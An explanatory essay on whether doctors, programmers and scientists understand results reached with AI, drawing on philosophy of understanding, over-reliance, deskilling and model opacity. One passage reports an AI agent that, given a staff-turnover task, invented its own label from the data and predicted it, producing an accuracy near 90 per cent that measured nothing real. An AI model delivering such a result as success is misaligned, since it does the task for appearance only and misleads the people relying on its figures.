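# Whether people who work with AI understand their results

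## What there is to understand when AI helps with the work

Doctors, programmers, scientists and mathematicians now reach many of their results with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). A system marks a suspicious patch on a scan, estimates a risk or writes a program, and a person accepts the output, changes it or rejects it. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, medicine and software engineering have studied whether that person understands the result, which is a separate question from whether the result is correct. They focus on practitioners, people who do skilled work and are responsible for the results. Understanding something here means grasping why it is so, which people show by explaining it, predicting from it and applying it to new cases.

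Suppose two programmers, at two different online shops, each ask an AI model for code that retries a payment when the connection drops. They get the same twenty lines, the lines pass every test, and both programmers submit them. A colleague then asks each of them why the code never charges a customer twice. One answers that it creates an identifying key once, before the first attempt, and sends that key again with every retry, so the payment server recognises a repeat and ignores it. She adds that the protection would vanish if somebody moved the key's creation inside the retry loop, because every attempt would then look like a new purchase. The other programmer can say only that the tests pass. (The fault she warns of comes from an example by Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, a paper on what software teams lose when they stop working out changes for themselves.)

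Only one of these programmers has what the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, called a theory of the program. Someone with the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why the part is as it is, and work out a good change when the demands on the program change. Naur argued that neither the program text nor its documentation fully carries this knowledge. People who work with AI-written code have arrived at a similar test. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, collected 76 articles and posts, mostly by practitioners, and one of the writers wants the author of a change to explain "the happy path, the failure modes, and why this approach was chosen". The happy path is what happens when nothing goes wrong.

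### The patient, the tool and the method

In most work with AI, there are three things to understand, and people easily confuse them. The first is the subject matter, such as why a patient is ill or why a payment went through twice. The second is the tool, including how it gets from an input to an output and where it fails. The third is the practitioner's own procedure, specifically why this method, with these data, suits this problem.

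*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mathematically between understanding the subject matter and understanding the tool, for tasks in which a model sorts cases into classes. Let X be a case, such as a patient's scan. A function f gives the true answer f(X), tumour or no tumour, and a function g gives the model's output g(X). The model's error z(X) equals 1 where f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 everywhere else. A person has a rough version of each function in mind, and the distance between that version and the real function measures how well the person understands it. Doctors and judges mostly need to understand f. A model's developers care most about z, so that they can change g, and an auditor wants to know whether g and z comply with the law. The measure separates knowledge of the disease from knowledge of the software, but it falls short of understanding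 in the full sense, since somebody could match f on every test case by rote.

It leaves out the procedure, because it takes the question and the true answers as given. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong there, using a task from a company's hiring process. The task is to predict which employees will leave, using a table of workplace data that does not record who left. When the researchers simply gave the brief to an AI agent (a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself), the agent used some of the columns to invent a label for who left, then predicted that label from the same columns. The accuracy was around 90 per cent or higher, but it did not measure how well the model predicted who would leave, because the model was only recovering a rule the agent had invented. A manager who knew a great deal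 about why people quit, and exactly how the prediction algorithm works, could still report that figure to the board.

The other combinations are also easy to imagine. A radiologist may know what pneumonia does to a lung but not know that the detector she uses does badly on children. The engineer who built the detector may know its error rates for children but be unable to say what is wrong with a particular child. A statistician who knows little about lungs and nothing about how the detector works may see at once that the hospital tested it on the same scans it had learned from, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how well it works on new ones.

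Knowing an AI tool involves several kinds of understanding. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, distinguishes between a general idea of how AI systems behave, knowledge of the dental applications and their limits, and the ability to judge a particular output against the clinical evidence. A dentist could have the general idea and still be unable to judge an output. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) distinguishes understanding why a model made one decision from understanding the model as a whole. It argues that the first requires some of the second, because a person needs some idea of how the model works to say what it would have decided if the patient had been ten years older.

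People can sometimes understand one of the three objects without understanding the others, but not always. A doctor who can see the tumour can ignore how the detector works. But if a model's output is the only evidence for a claim about the world, understanding the claim requires knowing something about the model. How much is disputed. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) follows the philosopher Emily Sullivan in holding that people can understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the model's computation, as long as they know what the model's results mean and have evidence that those results describe the phenomenon.

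### A correct result and an understood one

A verified finding is a result that people have checked by accepted methods and found correct, whether or not anyone can say why it holds. An understood finding is a verified finding that people can also explain, defend and contest. Chen and colleagues' functions provide a simple example of the difference. Suppose a model is asked whether a scan shows a tumour, and it answers yes. If a reliable source tells the doctor that the model is wrong, she can conclude with certainty that there is no tumour. She then knows the right answer but still doesn't know what the shadow on the scan is.

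Everyday knowledge has the same gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, a person can see that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about why it rains. To understand even a spilled cup of coffee, they have to connect it with something else, such as the knee that jolted the table. Philosophers disagree about what these connections are and what it takes to grasp them.

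The gap is hard to see from outside because the finished work looks the same whether or not the person understands it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) relay the case of a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who struggled when asked to give the reasoning behind a "flawless" AI-generated patient note. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) argues more generally that two doctors can use the same system and reach the same decision when one has done most of the reasoning and the other very little, so an evaluation that scores only decisions will miss the difference. Asking the doctors how sure they feel won't reveal it, because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Zhu and colleagues don't treat confidence or finding an explanation clear as sufficient evidence of understanding.

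Understanding can also go out of date. In Ginac's version of the payment example, an engineer designed the retry code three years ago and knows it better than anyone. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes to it, each of which passes every test. Then customers report double charges. She goes straight to the check she designed to stop duplicates. It still works, but one of the changes moved the place where the code creates the key, so every retry now arrives with a new one. She hasn't forgotten anything, but she understands the system as it was before the changes.

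### Why it matters in practice

One reason is that understanding helps people catch errors, above all errors that look like success. The staff-turnover model's 90 per cent accuracy does not look wrong, and only someone who asks where the record of departures came from will find the fault. Understanding also helps people find a fault faster after it has done damage. One writer in the collection by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who knows the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Those figures are illustrative rather than measured, but it is plausible that the search would take longer, because a person with no idea how a system works has no particular place to start looking.

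Understanding also carries over to cases that the original work never covered. Naur describes programmers who set out to extend another group's compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run). They had the full program text, ample documentation and plenty of motivation, but several of their proposals ignored facilities the design already had and relied on patches that would have ruined its simplicity. The original group spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. According to Naur, there are usually many ways to make a change that all give the correct program behavior, and only someone who has the theory can see the differences among them. His evidence is a handful of cases from his own and his contacts' experience, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

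People also need to know how to do the work themselves when the tool is down or gives an answer that nobody trusts. Ginac quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who worried that former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her time, and that the systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators, who had never run the process by hand, would not have those skills.

Finally, practitioners have to answer for what they deliver, and the rules differ in what they require people to understand. LLVM, an open-source project that maintains tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool but holds them fully accountable for the code. They should understand the work itself well enough to answer questions about it during review. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is concerned with understanding the tool.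 It requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a way that lets the people who oversee it understand its relevant capacities and limitations. A doctor could meet the European standard without being able to explain her diagnosis, and a programmer could satisfy LLVM's reviewers while knowing nothing about language models.

This doesn't mean that everyone must understand everything. Programmers have long used libraries whose code they never read, and Tavantzis and colleagues think one person's ignorance isn't necessarily a problem as long as someone on the team can fill the gap. Philosophers disagree about how much people would still need to understand if a tool almost never made mistakes. Zhu and colleagues think a good deal of understanding would still be worth having, because people use what they understand to decide what to do next and what they want.

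### The tools and the vocabulary

Three kinds of tool recur in research on this question. Detectors mark places on images. During a colonoscopy, for example, a detector draws a box on the video over a possible polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. Prediction models turn a record into a number or a class, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis. Language models write answers, summaries, proofs or code in reply to a request. These tools differ a good deal in what a practitioner can check. An endoscopist can look inside the box and judge the tissue. Checking whether a predicted risk of 12 per cent for one patient is right takes the records of many patients. A language model often gives reasons for its answer, but they can read just as smoothly when they are wrong.

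Such reasons are one form of *AI explanation*, which is information shown with an output to explain why the system gave it. Another is a coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most affected the result. Greengrass cautions that an explanation of this sort may not match the computation it describes, so a doctor has to check it too. By contrast, a doctor can examine the rules of an established clinical score directly.

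A process is *opaque* to a user who does not know or cannot follow its relevant steps, so opacity depends on the user. A large neural network is opaque to almost everyone, while a simple risk formula that a company keeps secret is opaque to a hospital that uses it but clear to the company.

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who adopts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the symptoms. Some definitions, including the one in that paper, also cover handing over a decision that a person ought to keep. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that over-reliance is a behavior, not a feeling, so a doctor can distrust a tool and still over-rely on it. The opposite failure, rejecting correct advice, is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*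 (2026) warns that when a tool is usually right, a person who accepts all its advice will score well without distinguishing good advice from bad.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: people act on incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system failed to flag. A radiologist who misses a shadow on a lung because the detector drew no box around it may still understand such shadows very well. Ginac proposes prompting the person to check, in order to distinguish a lapse from a lack of understanding. If the radiologist then finds the problem, her attention had slipped, but if she still can't find it, she lacks the understanding to do so.

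*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. For example, an endoscopist who once found polyps reliably by eye might, after years of using a detector, miss them when it is switched off. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training, as with a student who has only ever read X-rays that were already marked. Medical writers add *mis-skilling*, in which a learner picks up faulty reasoning from wrong AI output. All three concern *unassisted performance*, or how well a person does the task when the AI is unavailable. This is close to understanding but not the same, since an endoscopist who has become worse at seeing polyps can probably still explain what they are and why they matter.

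### Which evidence can answer which question

Philosophical argument can settle what ought to count as understanding and whether a reliable tool makes it unnecessary, but finding out how many doctors or programmers have it requires observation. Controlled experiments give some people an AI tool or an AI explanation and withhold it from others, so they can show whether the tool caused a difference, at least for those people and that task. When the experimenters take the AI away afterwards, they can also see what people can do alone. Records from hospitals and offices show whether skill changed in real work after AI arrived, though other things may have changed in the same months. Surveys and interviews show what practitioners do and what they believe about their own understanding, though those beliefs can be mistaken.

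Findings of different kinds can't simply be combined. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (2026), by Katie Cottingham, the medical educator Laurah Turner says that two studies that seem to contradict each other are not really comparable, because they differ in population, design and specialty. Cases from science and mathematics help answer a narrower question, whether a field can have a verified finding that nobody in it can yet explain. A single good case is enough to show that this is possible, but it doesn't show how common such findings are.

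## What philosophers count as understanding

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science regarded understanding as a feeling and saw little use for it in their work. Carl Hempel, whose writings in the 1960s helped make scientific explanation a respectable subject, warned that a bad explanation may still give people "a sense of having attained some understanding", whereas science needs explanations that people can test against experience. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, explaining why a metal bar rusted means deriving the rusting from the moisture in the air, the composition of the bar and a law that connects them with rust. The derivation is just as good if it gives readers no feeling of understanding.

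The feeling of understanding misleads people. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling moves a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. The philosopher Stephen Grimm's *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) describes someone who finds the refrigerator dark and warm, notices that its cord is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped. But if a short circuit stopped the refrigerator and somebody pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire, the person doesn't understand why it stopped, however sure they feel.

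Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, replied to Hempel's worry by arguing that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The refrigerator example shows why it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary because a mechanic who has explained the same fault a hundred times may explain it correctly again without feeling anything special. Michael Friedman had already pointed out in 1974 that a psychological element doesn't make understanding merely subjective. Knowledge also has a psychological element, since knowing something involves believing it, but few people think knowledge is merely subjective.

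### What a person has to grasp

Suppose a patient develops a rash a week after starting three new drugs. An AI system analyzes the patient's record and identifies one of the drugs, the antibiotic amoxicillin, as the cause. The system is reliable, its answer is correct, and the doctor believes it. It isn't obvious whether she now understands why her patient has a rash.

A tradition that goes back at least to Aristotle implies that she does, because it holds that people understand why something happened when they know its cause. Critics think this makes understanding too easy. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a boy comes home to find that his house has burned down. The fire chief, a reliable source, tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy presumably now knows the cause, but he has no idea how faulty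 wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why his house burned down. For the same reason, the doctor may not understand the rash.

Grimm defends the tradition by distinguishing two ways of knowing a cause. The boy can simply accept what the chief says and repeat it to his friends, or he can see how the fire depended on the wiring and so realise that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. Similarly, a pupil can learn from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and from a teacher that this is a necessary truth, without seeing for himself that the answer could not have been anything else. For Grimm, people understand why something happened when they see how it depended on its cause, and they show this by answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

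Understanding of this sort comes in degrees. A cook whose eyes water knows that the onions are the cause and that the colour of her shirt is irrelevant. A chemist also knows that chopping onions releases certain sulphur compounds, and can therefore predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would have the same effect, and that an onion bred without them would not. Grimm holds that both have understanding, but that the chemist has more. He argues that if the cook's knowledge didn't count, it would be hard to say why the chemist's should, since someone could always ask for the underlying physics. He also extends the account beyond causes in the ordinary sense. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, although his death didn't physically act on her, and a theorem depends on the facts in its proof although they don't cause it.

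In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens says that to understand an event, a person must grasp a correct explanation of it, which sets out the event's causes and leaves out whatever made no difference to it. An explanation of the rash includes the amoxicillin and the patient's sensitivity to it, because without either one the other facts no longer lead to a rash. It leaves out the glass of water with which the patient swallowed the pills, because the other facts still lead to a rash without it. The explanation has the form of an argument whose conclusion is that the patient gets a rash. Strevens thinks that by following how the premises force the conclusion, a person can grasp how the causes force the effect.

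Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists abilities instead. Someone who understands why a fact holds can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can work out the fact from the reason, and supply the reason when she hears only the fact. She can also do this in similar cases, where both the fact and the reason are slightly different. Hills calls this cognitive control. In an earlier example of hers, a person learns from a trustworthy authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, but has no answer when somebody asks about fish or about animals that live in better conditions. The ability to handle similar cases is the best test of understanding in this list, because a person with a good memory and some skill at paraphrase could do much of the rest without understanding.

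Some philosophers doubt that these abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge also requires ability, since a driver who knows that the light is red must be able to notice when it turns green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". They disagree with Hills about whether understanding is a distinct mental state, but neither denies that people who understand things have such abilities. An examiner could therefore use Hills's list without settling the dispute.

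De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, start from what working scientists do and offer two linked criteria. The first is that a phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it. The second is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without making exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a swarm of moving molecules can see without an equation that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

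The words "in a particular context" matter because one group of scientists may find a theory easy to think with while another struggles to use it. According to *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that this depends above all on the scientists' skills. The criteria also concern what scientists can understand, rather than what a given person does understand. Read literally, they count the rash as understandable as long as immunologists have an intelligible theory of such rashes, whatever this doctor knows. Applying them to her means asking whether the theory is intelligible to her.

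The table applies each account to three doctors who all know that amoxicillin caused the rash.

| Account | Accepts the AI system's word and nothing more | Also sees that without the drug there would be no rash | Also knows how the immune system reacts to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the cause is enough | Understands | Understands | Understands |
| Grimm | Does not | Understands a little | Understands more |
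| Strevens | Does not | Probably does not | Does, if she can follow how the causes produce the rash |
| Hills | Does not | Does not, if similar cases defeat her | Does, if she can handle similar cases |
| de Regt and Dieks | Does not | Does not | Does, if she can predict from the theory |

The accounts differ most on the doctor in the middle column. She can work out that the patient should stop taking amoxicillin, but if a colleague suggests ampicillin instead, she can't tell that it is closely related chemically and may well cause the same reaction. She also can't explain why the rash took a week to appear or predict whether it would appear faster next time. Grimm's view that understanding comes in degrees fits her well, since she understands enough to stop one drug but not enough to choose another. Anyone judging whether a doctor understands her AI-assisted diagnosis therefore has to decide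 how far the questions should go beyond the current patient.

### Whether telling someone is enough

All the accounts in the table except the simplest agree that the AI system's statement alone hasn't given the doctor understanding. Many philosophers think that statements in general can't give understanding by themselves. A passenger who hears from a reliable source that the next train arrives at 4:15 then knows it too, but Myles Burnyeat wrote in 1980 that "understanding is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is."

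Grimm gives the example of a driver whose speedometer and other gauges have stopped working. His mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad. The driver has an excellent reason to believe this, but still can't see how a bad switch would stop the gauges from working. In mathematics, someone can be told every detail and still have this problem. A student may accept that the key to a proof is that one number divides another, and then accept every remaining step on the teacher's word, without ever seeing why the theorem holds.

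Philosophers commonly give two explanations for why people don't usually come to understand something by being told about it. Linda Zagzebski argues that people have to grasp things for themselves, so nobody can get understanding from someone else. Alison Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and that people can't usually acquire an ability, such as swimming, by being told things.

The obvious objection is that good teachers do convey understanding. Sometimes a single word is enough. In another of Grimm's examples, someone asks why a friend is late, hears "traffic" from the friend, and understands at once. Kenneth Boyd argues that understanding passes from speaker to hearer much as knowledge does, if the hearer already has the right concepts. Zagzebski's argument also seems to rule out passing on knowledge, because nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either, yet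 people do gain knowledge from being told things.

The objection shows that telling can sometimes produce understanding, but most of the original observation still holds. "Traffic" works as an explanation because the hearer has sat in traffic and knows how it affects a journey. A teacher explaining diabetes to a class without comparable background has to build that background by setting problems, seeing where the students go wrong and trying another example. She conveys understanding largely by making them practise the abilities on Hills's list. Similarly, "Amoxicillin caused it" may be all an allergy specialist needs to understand the rash, but it gives a first-year medical student only a fact to repeat.

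Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can gain understanding when she is right by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader who happens to pick up the one accurate book about the Comanches when most of the others are full of errors. He thinks she can understand why the Comanches dominated the southern plains, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together. Grimm replies that luck that rules out knowledge also rules out understanding. Pritchard takes the middle position that a person can gain understanding by luckily choosing a good source among bad ones, but not from a source that is right only by chance. So a doctor who happened to pick the one sound diagnostic system out of five could come to understand the rash with its help, but not if she had used a bad system that happened to name amoxicillin. Whether she needs to know how the system works is a separate question.

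### Whether every part must be true

Few philosophers think that people can understand why an event happened while being wrong about its cause. A doctor who blames the wrong drug for a rash doesn't understand why the patient has it, even if her explanation is coherent. It is harder to say what counts as understanding a whole subject, because nearly everyone who understands one also believes some falsehoods about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that if a single mistake ruled out understanding, recognised experts wouldn't understand their own fields.

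Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that a person can have some understanding of a subject even when their central beliefs about it are false. She describes a child in second grade who thinks that human beings descended from apes. On the more sophisticated view, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child is wrong about the main point, but she has some grasp of evolution and is clearly better off than someone who thinks that humans didn't evolve. Copernicus believed that the Earth moves round the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and later astronomers replaced the idea that the Earth simply moves round the sun with the idea that the two move relative to each other. Elgin thinks it would be absurd to deny that Copernicus understood the planets better than his predecessors did.

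Scientists also use falsehoods on purpose. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose molecules take up no room and don't attract one another, and no such gas exists. Pritchard replies that this needn't involve any false belief, because scientists accept the law knowing that it is a convenient fiction. Elgin grants this. A scientist who took the law for a literal description of real gases would understand them less well. But the reply doesn't apply to the child or to Copernicus, who believed what they said.

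If understanding did not require truth at all, a person with an elaborate delusion could count as understanding events that never took place. Students also sometimes say they thought they understood a subject until they saw their grade, which would make no sense if coherent beliefs were enough. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, offers a way to allow useful falsehoods without allowing delusions. He argues that the crucial condition is intelligibility, not truth, but he also ties understanding to the ability to use a theory to predict how a system behaves. The gas law meets this standard because its predictions are good for many real gases under ordinary conditions.

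This suits the way doctors think. The idea that the immune system "mistakes" amoxicillin for an invader is oversimplified, but a doctor who uses it will correctly expect a second course of the drug to cause trouble. It would mislead her if she applied it to every rash that follows a drug, because some drugs irritate the skin without any immune reaction. To understand the rash using this idea, she needs some sense of where it doesn't apply.

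### Two accounts made for science with AI

None of these philosophers had AI tools mainly in mind. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied de Regt and Dieks's criteria to them, after asking dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas. The paper begins with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every physics experiment and chemical reaction. The oracle would transform technology, but scientists would still want to understand where its predictions come from. Finding the best possible battery material by computer wouldn't count as understanding either, unless chemists could use the principle behind it elsewhere without rerunning the computation.

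Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for AI and other advanced computing. In the first, the computer works as a microscope, showing people what they cannot observe by experiment. Simulations of the coronavirus, for example, revealed that the sugar molecules on its spike protein had functions biologists hadn't known about. In the second, it is a source of inspiration. One program searched for new quantum experiments and found a design that produced far more entanglement, a kind of link between particles, than the researchers expected. They worked out why, and could then apply the principle without the program. In both roles, people have to do the understanding themselves, by turning a surprising output into an idea they can use in other situations.

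In the third role, the computer is itself an agent of understanding. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in their survey or in the scientific literature. They propose that a machine would qualify if it could recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it could pass its understanding on to a human expert. They describe a test for the second condition, which involves a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, who may be a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. The referee then questions the teacher and student separately, in various contexts. If the referee can't distinguish between the quality of their explanations, and the explanations are not trivial, the teacher has understanding.

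The test demands a lot of the student, whatever it shows about machines. She has to explain the theory without the teacher's help and in situations the lesson may not have covered, which is close to what Hills asks for. The test also avoids the problem with testimony, because a student who had merely accepted each statement would fail when the referee changed the context. But Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanation is true. A persuasive teacher could pass on a coherent but false theory, and teacher and student could both do well, so anyone who used the test on doctors or engineers would have to check the theory separately.

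In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* (2025), the philosopher Michael Stuart proposes that a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to reach her goals, and if she deserves credit for having gained those skills. He requires skill, not just ability, because someone with sharp eyesight has an ability but doesn't understand more than a person whose eyesight is slightly worse. An expert who can find a tumour on an X-ray learned to do so through practice and controls how she does it, so Stuart counts this as understanding even if she can't explain her method. He leaves open whether a person must also recognise her own skill. That requirement would exclude a gifted climate modeller who wrongly thinks she is bad at her work.

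Stuart argues that the other kinds of understanding often depend on this one. Scientists need skill to build an explanation out of a theory, and they have to learn how to use a concept such as enthalpy. The requirement that understanding deserve credit is easier to question. Zagzebski observes that people understand a stop sign almost effortlessly, and Stuart has to call this a deviant case in which the understanding earns no praise. A hospital that wants to know whether a doctor can work without her software will also care much more about whether she has the skill than how hard she worked for it.

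The same requirement leads Stuart to deny that current AI systems have pragmatic understanding. He assumes, in line with the majority view among philosophers, that these systems can't be responsible for what they do. They can still increase people's understanding, as tools or, in a looser sense, as collaborators. Someone who learns to use a model well first gains understanding of the model. She gains understanding of its subject only to the extent that she also gets better at dealing with that subject.

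AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Krenn and colleagues considered it an oracle that had not directly given scientists new understanding, because scientists could not use it to see the consequences of a theory for themselves. Stuart, by contrast, holds that any laboratory using AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, which belongs to the scientists and their instruments together. Stuart and Krenn's group could agree on everything the laboratory's members can do with and without AlphaFold, and still disagree about whether that counts as understanding.

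Stuart's and Hills's accounts also differ on whether losing a skill means losing understanding. By Hills's standard, an endoscopist whose eye for polyps has weakened because she depends on a detector still understands polyps as well as before, as long as she can explain them and reason about unfamiliar cases. By Stuart's, she has lost some understanding, because her trained eye was itself a form of it.

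## Whether a reliable tool needs to be understood

A doctor who learns from an AI system that amoxicillin caused a rash may want to know how the system reached its answer. If the system is a large neural network, nobody can tell her in full. Its answer comes from millions of multiplications by numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and even the network's builders can't say what most of them do. Some philosophers think this stops her from understanding the rash through the system. Others think she mainly needs evidence that connects the system's answers with real patients. Still others think a good enough record of correct answers entitles her to believe the next one, whether or not she understands it.

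### Steps nobody can follow

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, gave an influential definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" then. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A hospital can understand a company's secret risk formula once the company publishes it, but a large neural network stays opaque even when everyone can read its weights, partly because people calculate too slowly. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than nine years, without a break, to check a single answer from a network with 300 million weights.

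Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, restate the definition by treating a computation as a very long argument, which is opaque to someone who can't access and check all its steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds this too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The nine-year calculation supports his view, because at the end the doctor would know that the arithmetic was right but still not know why this patient's record led to amoxicillin rather than one of the other two drugs.

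Beisbart also separates opacity from the question of whether a model describes the world correctly. A climate simulation may yield a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. Checking every calculation would show whether the computer had solved the model's equations correctly, but not whether the real sea will behave like the one in the model. Conversely, people could come to trust the simulation's predictions by comparing them with tide gauge readings for decades, without following the calculations.

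### The missing link

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is a lack of evidence that the model matches it. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, whose workings are fully visible. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. Whenever more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves the board is segregated, although any coin would stay where it was with only 30 per cent of its own kind around it.

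Anyone can follow this model, but at first it showed only how individual preferences could produce segregation. To explain why actual cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that real families move because of such preferences. They found limited evidence of this only many years later. If institutional racism had turned out to cause all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, however well people understood how the model worked. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject *link uncertainty*.

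Sullivan grants that knowing nothing about how a model works would be a serious obstacle to understanding. Someone who knew only that Schelling's model turns mixed boards into segregated ones would learn very little about segregation. But it makes no difference whether the model's rule runs on a checkerboard or a computer, or in which programming language. Sullivan places neural networks between these extremes. Their builders can't interpret most of the weights, but they know what data the network was trained on, how training corrected its errors and how well it did on new cases. They can also estimate which parts of a picture affected a result, which can reveal, for instance, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

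Sullivan then compares neural networks that she takes to be equally opaque. One learned to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, from labelled pictures of moles. Its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, and they decide which moles to biopsy largely by looking at them. When the network flags a mole, a doctor can therefore connect the result with something she knows and explain to the patient why a biopsy makes sense. However, the network learned mostly from pictures of white skin and is unreliable on other skin tones.

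The other medical network, Deep Patient, learned from the hospital records of about 700,000 people. Its developers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, and found that it improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. One of them, Joel Dudley, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the problem is a lack of evidence about what the network is detecting, rather than ignorance of how it works. The network did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a poor clue to who is ill. For other diseases, then, the network may partly have been picking up doctors' decisions to order a test. A doctor who saw a high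 predicted risk of schizophrenia could not tell whether the record held an early sign of the illness or a sign that a colleague already suspected it. Clinical trials or long-term studies could provide that evidence, and Sullivan thinks the network could then help people understand how the disease develops, even if it remained opaque.

Her most extreme case is a network that predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures of each person, it distinguished gay from straight men with 91 per cent accuracy, and lesbian from straight women with 83 per cent. Its creators said this supported a theory that hormones before birth shape both the face and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

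The comparison gives good reason to think that evidence about the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because all the networks in it are equally opaque. Testing that would require two models backed by equally good evidence, only one of which people could follow. Schelling's checkerboard and a computer version of it come close, but everyone knows the rule by which the coins move in both versions. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) relays this objection from earlier critics. People usually don't know the rule a neural network follows.

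Buijsman and Durán also discuss a climate example that shows how an opaque model can gain support. A machine learning model and a simple physical model with one equation both reproduce the warming of the past century only when they include human causes. That agreement is a reason to trust the machine learning model on this point. But the equation had already shown that people caused the warming, and they doubt that anyone could have strengthened the link enough without the equation.

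### What people fail to know about a network

Shech and Tamir (2023), in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, object that people can be ignorant of a model's details in importantly different ways. The colour of the ink on an underground map doesn't affect what a traveller can learn from it, but the pattern of connections between stations does. They argue that examining a neural network's inner layers can show how it organises information about its subject, and so improve people's understanding of that subject. They also think "link uncertainty" covers two separate problems. A model may lack empirical support, or its data may misrepresent what people want to study.

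Sullivan replies in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* that whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language is irrelevant to a doctor studying melanoma, but it may matter to an engineer who wants to know why the program crashes. She largely welcomes the distinction between two kinds of weak link and adds her own example. A neural network predicted very accurately which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk was low in the data, but only because hospitals were already treating them differently. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive.

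Opacity matters in this case too. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, has said that the researchers discovered the problem through a simpler model they had built from the same data. That model consisted of readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Any doctor could see that something was wrong with it. The same pattern would have been much harder to spot in the neural network. Sullivan accepts that people sometimes need to know which features a model relies on to judge the link. She claims that this is one of several ways to get the evidence, and that people needn't follow the whole computation. Her claim is easier to defend than the idea that opacity is harmless, but it leaves doctors with a practical problem whenever looking inside the model is the only good way to check.

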